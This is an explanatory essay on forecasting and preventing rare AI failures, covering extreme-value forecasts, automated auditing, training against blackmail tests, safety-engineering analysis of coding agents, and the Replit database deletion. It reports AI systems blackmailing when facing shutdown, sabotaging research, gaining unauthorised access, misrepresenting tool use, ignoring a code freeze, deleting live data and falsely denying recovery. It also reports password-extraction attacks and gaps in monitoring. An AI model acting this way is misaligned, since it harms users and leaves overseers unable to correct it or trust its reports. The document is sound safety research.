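*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the randomness in a model's answers to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish a prompt that fails once in a billion answers from one that fails once in 50, whereas the elicitation probability measures how likely each is to fail.

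The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high: log(share) ≈ aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n prompts, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

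The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. The largest values from many distributions follow one of a few limiting distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one half:

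| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

The developer would have about a 98% chance of seeing no failures with one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts. The same line predicts five or six failures with one answer to each of 100,000 prompts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses must have been very large.

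A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. A low forecast is more dangerous than a high one because a developer may release a model based on it.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers. A model can give the same dangerous information in other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have taken too much computation.

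### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined what happens when this assumption fails. They told a small model to keep a password secret and tried to extract it with several families of attack. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the later prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which means the typical error roughly doubled.

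Forecasts can also be too low when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In the same game, 0.32% of the prompts had endings that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the line was fitted only to ordinary attacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found the problem with real prompts. They forecast the highest probability that a reply to user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

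They retrained the model until the forecast fit. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and penalised the gap between the forecast and the highest scores in the large set. On new passwords, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak also fell. But they tested the retrained models only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training, so the results don't show whether retraining helps against kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

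### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities with importance sampling. They changed a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted its answers to correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10 and the original with probability 1 in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial models.

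The same experiments showed that the result for one wording of a request is a poor predictor of the result for another. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance after an ordinary rewording with the same meaning.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's answers. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, produces variations on them and repeats the process. Suppose it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts produce results severe enough to count as failures. The estimated probability of failure is then 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They used this method to study excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,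 among other models. However, the prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical procedure, which people do not type, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as failure rates in actual use.

### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead took real conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, OpenAI ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the two sets of rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

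When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the usual tests were right 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

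The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

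That suggests changes in what people ask were a smaller problem than one might expect, at least between successive versions of the same product. However, a new version with new abilities may attract requests that don't appear in old conversations. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the topics, vocabulary and meaning of text all shift over time, and that models do best on text from close to their training period. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better starting point than older ones, as Williams and colleagues also concluded.

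Even a large simulation can miss rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation, as in importance sampling.

### Automated auditing: a find is not a rate

Developers can also search for failures through automated auditing, in which an auditor model invents situations and tries them on a target model, and a judge model assesses the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this, in October 2025. According to Anthropic, a person writes a short instruction, such as a suspicion to investigate. The auditor then sends messages to the target, invents tools for it and makes up their results. If a conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can go back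 to an earlier point and try something else. The judge picks out the most interesting transcripts for people to read.

In Petri's first tests, 14 models went through 111 scenarios. Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved least often, and that deception was more common in Kimi K2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several models reported wrongdoing when the acts in a scenario were harmless, apparently because the scenario resembled a scandal. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, comparisons of newer models and measures to make the scenarios more realistic, since models may recognise a test.

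An audit can reveal both the hazardous behaviour and a condition that triggers it, which is what an engineer needs to start a repair. It can't show how often the behaviour will happen, because that also depends on how often users create the triggering condition. Suppose a model deceives the auditor in 20 of 111 scenarios, or 18%. If real users create comparable situations in 1 conversation in 1,000, there would be about 180 deceptions per million conversations. If they do so in 1 conversation in a million, there would be about 0.18 per million.

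Importance sampling also makes failures more common than they are in use, but researchers can calculate by how much and correct for it. Audit results can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to produce the situation that an auditor reached on its fourth attempt. A ranking of models by audit results therefore applies to the auditor's scenarios, and the order could be different in everyday use.

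A clean audit can be stronger evidence of safety than a clean test set, depending on how well the audit separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur describes an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would not be evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real auditor would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

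### Training on the test, and training on reasons

Once a developer has found a failure, the obvious repair is to train the model on similar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared this with less direct methods. They used three tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the agent reads in company emails that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair.

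Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests. The researchers think this happened because its safety training consisted mostly of chats in which it had no tools. They believe that when the model acted as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

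They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Wrong actions on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and does nothing wrong | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more explanation of the ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3% |
| More examples with such explanations | 85 | About 1% |
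| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 | About 1% |

To get the better explanations, the researchers generated the examples with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training the model on the resulting answers.

The advice examples looked much less like the tests, since the AI had no tools and the dilemma belonged to someone else, but they worked as well as 28 times as much training on test-like dilemmas. They also generalised better to a separate automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training directly on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on such audits.

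The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the unfamiliar setting. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the advice examples left the rate at 19%, barely below where it started.

Another set of experiments started with a model that had not yet had chat training. The model was trained on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, then on ordinary chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tools and more varied instructions to the safety exercises also helped a little, even though no exercise required the model to use the tools.

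### Which repairs reach unknown failures?

In ISO's terms, direct training moves known hazardous scenarios from area 2 to area 1. It can leave area 3 as large as before, and it spoils the test as evidence about area 3. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

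There is good evidence that developers can repair failures they know about and can measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations, one at a time. It found training methods that improved the benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable. Claude was trying to improve those scores, so they do not show whether other failures became rarer.

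The advice examples and the constitution documents with stories have the best evidence of working on unknown failures, because both improved behaviour in situations that the training did not resemble. These failures were unknown only in a limited sense, since Anthropic's researchers already had the tests and audits that showed the improvement and could try many versions of the training data until the scores were good. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

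Later experience at Anthropic supports this caution. The company has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, yet *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. But Anthropic also attributed the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to what the blackmail test measures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

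A stronger test would use OpenAI's simulation method. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with the repair and one without, and have both continue the same large sample of real conversations. They would then look for every kind of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody had listed when training began. If the repaired copy also misbehaved less often in these unlisted ways, that would be direct evidence that the repair reduces unknown failures, at least those common enough to appear in the sample.

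## A coding agent inside an AI company: analysing the organisation around the model

Testing and retraining deal with the model. When an AI company uses its own model to write code, the outcome also depends on the people and software around the model: who sets its permissions, who reviews its code and how quickly someone can stop it. These arrangements can cause harm even if the model behaves as expected from its tests.

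Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic company of this kind. They reconstructed it from documents that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and assumed that it already had monitoring, human code review, restricted permissions and a way to report incidents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They applied three methods from safety engineering, the best known being System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

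### The four steps of STPA

STPA treats safety as a control problem, so an accident can happen without a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an airliner landing on a very wet runway. Its software allowed the pilots to use the thrust reversers, which slow the plane, only after landing. It detected a landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. The wheels slid on the water, the software did not detect the landing, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

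An analysis has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as deaths or a wrecked plane. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Designers must have some control over a hazard. For a nuclear plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, since nobody can control the wind that carries it to a city.
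2. **The control structure.** Analysts draw the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Each has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. On the wet runway, the software's process model was of a plane still in the air.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask in what circumstances it would be unsafe.
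4. **Scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely, and why a correct command might have no effect.

For the third step, Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for a plane's automatic brakes and for a safety team that can stop a coding agent:

| Command | Automatic brakes | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | The agent produces harmful output and nobody stops it |
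| Given | Braking during take-off | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| Given at the wrong time | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The team stops the agent after the harmful output |
| Given for the wrong length of time | Braking ends before the plane has slowed enough | Does not apply, because the command has no duration |

STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts record an unsafe command even if another safeguard would probably prevent the harm, because that safeguard might fail. The scenarios in the fourth step serve much the same purpose as ISO's insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but they can also include shortcomings in an approval procedure or a division of responsibilities.

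### From outdated safeguards to a late command

Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses from the point of view of their generic company, including the loss of secrets, reputation, revenue and human control over its code and infrastructure. They left harm to the public for a separate analysis, with society as the stakeholder.

One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do or how independently it works. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always be adequate for the model in use. A second constraint is that if they are not adequate, the company must notice the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work that they can cover.

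The control structure has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands.

One unsafe control action linked to this hazard is that the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. Four types of scenario could lead to this. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval. The warning may be held up on its way to the team, or buried among routine messages. Or the team may act quickly, but after other automated systems have picked up the harmful code.

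A rough example shows how a mismatch can produce a late command. According to the public documents, a person reviews a warning after about 30 minutes. Suppose approval takes another ten minutes and the agent takes one action every ten seconds. The agent will take 240 actions before the team stops it. If the company switches to a model five times as fast, the agent will take 1,200 actions in the same 40 minutes. Although the safety team is no slower, a response time that was adequate for the old model may be far too long for the new one.

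Faster approval would help with only one of the four types of scenario. It would not help, for example, when someone promptly gives a wrong command, as Waymo's remote assistant did. The company could also slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. The researchers propose this for the related hazard of an agent working faster than people can respond.

### Tasks with no named owner

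STPA requires a control structure to analyse, but the public documents omit parts of it. Carlucci and colleagues looked for these gaps with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a related method for checking a written plan of how a system should operate. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so the team compiled one from laws, safety policies and reports on individual models. The compiled plan contains 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a command, something to control and a source of feedback.

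For four of the 21, the documents do not say who the controller is:

- keeping the model's access rights up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the model's use inside the company and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk assessments and incident reports, so someone presumably produces them. The researchers stress that people may be responsible for this work without being publicly named.

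The documents describe the technical restrictions on the agent in more detail, but do not identify who writes and updates the rules behind them. Reviewers check each code change separately, so if nobody is responsible for the rules as a whole, many small exceptions may add up to a much looser policy without anyone noticing.

The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany shows why someone needs to be responsible for checking a design's assumptions. The designers of the planes' collision-avoidance system assumed that pilots would follow its instructions over conflicting ones from an air traffic controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to Leveson and Thomas, the airline involved had not provided this training for a long time. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking, or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

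The team reports that the documents name a senior safety officer who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can reduce it. This finding is less convincing than the others, because the team's own list of control relationships also gives this officer the power to restrict deployment. The clearer gap is that the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use.

### When ordinary variation adds up

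An organisation can have a named owner for every task and still become less safe, because people adjust how they work from day to day. Analysts use Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that arises when these adjustments coincide. *Introduction to FRAM* describes success and failure as having the same source. For example, skimming routine changes saves a reviewer time on most days but can also cause them to miss a flaw.

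In FRAM, analysts first list a system's activities, called functions. They describe each function by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it and its time limits. They connect two functions wherever the output of one serves as an input, a resource or another aspect of the other. Then they ask how each function normally varies, what happens when several vary at once, and how to dampen the harmful combinations. The *FRAM Handbook* (2018) stresses that the method assumes no particular structure or causes, whereas STPA starts from controllers and what they control.

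Carlucci and colleagues modelled four everyday functions: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for problems. Two further functions provide computing infrastructure and set policies. The policies regulate all four everyday functions, so loosening them can weaken every check at once.

In the pattern the researchers call correlated control drift, managers grant exceptions to permissions over several months, and the monitoring team deletes alert rules that have never caught anything real. The number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision makes sense by itself, but they all respond to the same influences, such as pressure to be productive and tiredness with false alarms, and they all reduce the margin of safety.

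FRAM does not calculate the effect, but simple arithmetic suggests how large it could be. If three independent checks each miss 10% of flaws, together they miss 1 in 1,000. If each drifts to missing 20%, together they miss 1 in 125, which is eight times as many even though each check misses only twice as many.

A change of model can immediately cause the mismatch between safeguards and abilities, because the monitoring system has been adjusted to the old model's behaviour and the new model behaves differently. Waymo's evidence about school buses became outdated in much the same way when an update changed the cars' predictions. The danger is greatest if staff start using the new model before testing is finished or before anyone has adjusted the monitoring.

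The agent reads existing code before it writes more, so its accepted changes become part of what it reads later. Over months, the agent increasingly shapes the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' sense of what normal code looks like. If it has a systematic bias, such as treating a certain safety check as redundant, that bias can end up in the tests that should detect it. Each change may look normal to reviewers because earlier changes have shifted what they compare it with.

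The agent also supplies an explanation with each change. Reviewers who read it first tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The researchers argue that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not solve the problem, but having them read the code first might.

To detect such changes early, Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends, with a date or event for checking each one and an action to take if it no longer holds. The collision-avoidance system in aircraft, for example, was designed for traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. A coding agent's safeguards depend on assumptions too, and some of the measures that Carlucci and colleagues suggest could test them:

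| Assumption | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have time to examine each change | The number of agent-written changes compared with review capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews |
| Exceptions to permissions are few and temporary | How many there are and how old they are |
| The safety team can act in time | The time from an alert to an intervention |

The team recommends that companies publish only summaries of these figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could be sensitive.

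### Prompts for AI systems

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts need to know what can go wrong with the kind of system they are examining. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) has a table of AI-specific causes that analysts can use as prompts, much as engineers apply guide words to a car's functions. Some of the prompts concern the people in charge. They may depend on the AI system so heavily that they will not switch it off, relax a rule after a lucky period without accidents, or overestimate or underestimate the system's capabilities.

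The worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags plans for bomb attacks. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations and can update the agent or take it out of service. Their unsafe control actions include leaving an inadequate agent in use, withdrawing it too late and returning it to service too soon.

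In one scenario, the overseers decide on an update, but testing and approval take so long that the suspects have meanwhile adopted new code words. In another, the overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from their samples and make the wrong correction.

The samples could mislead the overseers even if the calculation is correct, because a small random sample will usually miss a rare failure. STPA can lead an analyst to ask whether the overseers get adequate feedback, but the analyst needs statistics to answer the question.

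Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, but their prompts cover both specification gaps and goal misgeneralization, apparently because the framework treats both as mistakes in the overseers' process model. The overseers believe that the system pursues one goal when it pursues another, and their tests do not distinguish the two goals.

The CoinRun agent fits this description well, since its designers would have believed that its goal was to reach the coin. Describing the problem as a false belief avoids having to decide whether the agent has an insufficiency of specification or of performance. It also directs attention to what the overseers would need to see to correct the belief. But the framework offers no way to find out which goal the system has learned or to change it, so it can only complement experiments such as moving the coin.

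The table covers only human overseers and an AI system in operation. It leaves out systems that modify their own training and interactions between several agents. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for AI systems far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could at least show designers that they should not build it.

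### Candidate hazards and missing probabilities

All of these methods produce lists of what could go wrong. For the fourth step of STPA, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and used a second copy of the model to group them into 35 types. They describe the results as candidates, and acknowledge that the set may be incomplete and that using a language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

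They also chose not to rank the results. Ranking requires data on how often events happen, which companies do not publish, and they argue that estimates made without it would look more precise than they are. They had considered a quantitative model that assigns a probability to each step towards an accident, but nobody has divided loss of control into agreed steps, and there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate the probabilities.

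Leveson and Thomas distrust such probabilities even where engineers have calculated them. A manufacturer estimated that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In another case, engineers at a chemical company judged a catalyst harmless in the 1970s. Its composition later changed and it was involved in two explosions, but the company still treated it as harmless when designing a new plant, which then had a serious accident.

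These cases are a strong argument against ignoring a hazard because someone has calculated that it is unlikely. They are a weaker argument against estimating likelihood at all, because a company with 35 types of scenario has to decide which to deal with first. Companies already have some of the data for such estimates. OpenAI, for example, has reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. STPA can help engineers search for insufficiencies and triggers, as ISO 21448 requires, but it cannot establish whether the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion.

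The results also vary with the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues reply that this is normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. In their own analysis, they link the late stop command to outdated safeguards, but not to their separate hazard of an agent working faster than people can respond. Another analyst could easily have made the second link instead and concentrated on response times rather than the model's abilities. Because the links are written down, a reader can see the choice and question it.

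Analysts may disagree even earlier, when deciding which losses to include. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that harms from AI are often contested and that people don't agree on what outcome is acceptable, whereas everyone wants to prevent a plane crash. If a company's engineers or the public listed the losses, they might give revenue and reputation a different priority than its executives would.

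Automating the analysis does not remove this variation. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that uses language models and ran it with models from five companies. The tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, although differences between the systems may explain some of that range. Some of the apparent disagreement between models was only about wording. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models that had given the same controllers different names. The researchers also warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

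The lack of operational data is a more serious limitation. Carlucci and colleagues found more public information than they had expected, enough for a plausible control structure. But FRAM relies on observing how people actually work, which documents describing how they are supposed to work can't show. The researchers have not confirmed that drift or any of the other patterns occurs in a real company, and they leave developers to check each finding against their own controls. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's. Another assumption, that people and systems are doing their best, excludes agents that adapt to being tested.

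Carlucci and colleagues defend the methods by arguing that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings. That is true, but it is a low standard, since nobody expects such tests to reveal who may pause the model, and an ordinary audit might have found the same gaps. Leveson and Thomas report stronger evidence from other industries. In every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. In some cases where analysts did not know that an accident had happened, only STPA identified its cause. However, Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with any other method.

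Researchers could run the same kind of blind test for coding agents. They could describe a company as it was before a real incident, such as one of those in which Claude models gained unauthorised access during security tests, and ask several teams to analyse it without knowing what happened. Some teams would use STPA or FRAM and others an ordinary audit. The results would show which methods identify the cause, how many other hazards a company would have to investigate along with it, and how much the findings depend on who does the analysis.

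## Replit's deleted database: where the methods fail for open-ended agents

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a company with a safety team, code reviewers and a way to report incidents. Many people who use coding agents have none of these. Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave its agent to write and test it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app this way when the agent deleted the app's live database, although he had told it to change nothing.

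### What happened at SaaStr

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, and had been using Replit for about a week. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), on July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. The agent then deleted the database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

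Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register links those warnings to the agent's invention of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear what the warnings prohibited.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was about a week old. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not recover the data.

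Lemkin tried rolling the app back to an earlier saved state anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr treats the false answer partly as concealment, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have guessed.

Some of this story rests on much better evidence than the rest:

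| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Development work and the live app shared one database | Replit's documentation and SaaStr agree |
| The data came back | Lemkin reported it, but accounts differ on whether he or Replit restored it |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze and repeated the order | Lemkin's account. Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" problem in general terms |
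| Empty queries set off the deletion | The agent's own explanation, which Lemkin posted |
| The agent invented data to hide bugs | Lemkin's account |

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to CPO Magazine. Replit soon gave each app separate databases for development and live use. It also improved rollbacks, let the agent consult the documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan.

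### The driving analysis, step by step

An analyst can fill in every step of the car industry's procedure for this case, but many of the entries are guesses:

| Step | Entry for Replit | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | None reported | Fairly good, though only Replit's logs could rule out a coding error |
| Operational design domain | Any app a customer can describe | Guesswork, because nobody stated a boundary |
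| Functional insufficiency of the service | The agent could change live data, and no lock enforced the freeze | Good |
| Functional insufficiency of the agent | It did not treat the freeze as binding | Guesswork, because it may have misunderstood the freeze |
| Triggering condition | Database queries returned nothing | Guesswork, based on the agent's explanation |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent ran destructive commands on live data | Good |
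| Controllability | A rollback was available, but the agent denied it | Good for this case only |
| Severity | Days of disruption, or permanent loss | Guesswork beyond this case |
| Exposure | How often an agent meets the trigger with live data in reach | No public figure |
| Acceptance criterion | Fewer deletions than human developers cause | No statistics to set it |
| Length of test | Follows from the criterion | Impossible to calculate |

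The first serious difficulty is identifying the trigger. In Tempe, the car's recordings showed, second by second, what the software had detected and how it had classified it. In the Replit case, the agent's explanation is the only evidence that empty queries mattered. A language model can write a plausible reason for an action without access to the real cause, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit could test the explanation by restoring the session on a copy of the database and running it many times, with some queries returning records and others returning nothing. Outsiders can't do this without the full conversation and the same version of the model.

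The agent's own insufficiency is equally uncertain. If Lemkin's account is right, a missing prohibition cannot explain the deletion. Training may have taught the agent to repair whatever looks broken, even against instructions, or the agent may have misinterpreted the freeze as not covering the database.

The numerical steps fail for lack of data. Engineers can set a limit on false braking because countries publish collision statistics, but there is no similar count of databases that human developers delete by accident. Without that count, engineers can't set the criterion that the Poisson formula requires.

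Better records from Replit would fill some of these gaps. Others exist because the method relies on assumptions that hold reasonably well for cars but much less well for agents.

### Can anyone state the operating domain?

Engineers can define where an automated highway-driving system may operate by listing roads, speeds and weather. Replit advertises software creation for everyone, "entirely through natural language", which describes how users give instructions but does not limit the tasks. The operating environment is not limited either, because customers can connect an app to other databases and services.

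McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the safeguards a system needs depend on where it is used. A humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit to one axle, to each rear wheel or in other arrangements. Analysing every possible use turned out to be harder than analysing one actual vehicle. A coding agent also has many possible uses, but nobody can list them all.

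The best reply is to define a small domain for each task instead of one large one. *Assurance of AI Systems* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes such "micro-ODDs" among the ways to reduce the trust needed in a system's AI components. For a coding agent, the domain could be a list of files, commands and databases. If asked to reword the sign-up page, the agent would then be allowed to change one file and no databases.

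Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend "guards", simpler components that keep the whole system safe while assuming little or nothing about the AI inside it. They note that guards are difficult to build for cars, because a guard has to recognise other vehicles and usually needs AI to do so. A guard for Lemkin's database would only have had to check where a command was going, so in this respect the agent is easier to confine than a car. Waymo could similarly keep its cars off whole freeways, but not out of lanes that the cars failed to recognise as closed.

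However, someone has to define the domain for each task. Many of Replit's customers are not programmers and don't know which files a request will affect. If the agent defines the domain for them, the guard depends on the judgement of the system it is supposed to limit.

### Listing hazards and comparing their severity

AI companies' safety frameworks often start from capabilities. Google DeepMind's, for example, sets a threshold for models that can acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues argue that such capabilities are not hazards in the safety engineer's sense, because the harm depends on the application. An autonomous model could use its extra resources to draw pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer.

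Analysts can get further when the application is known. A list for Replit might include deleting live data, disclosing it, mixing in false records and misreporting test results. The list would show that separating the databases solves only part of the problem. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can no longer change live data but can still read a continuously updated copy. A mistaken or manipulated agent might still reveal customers' records.

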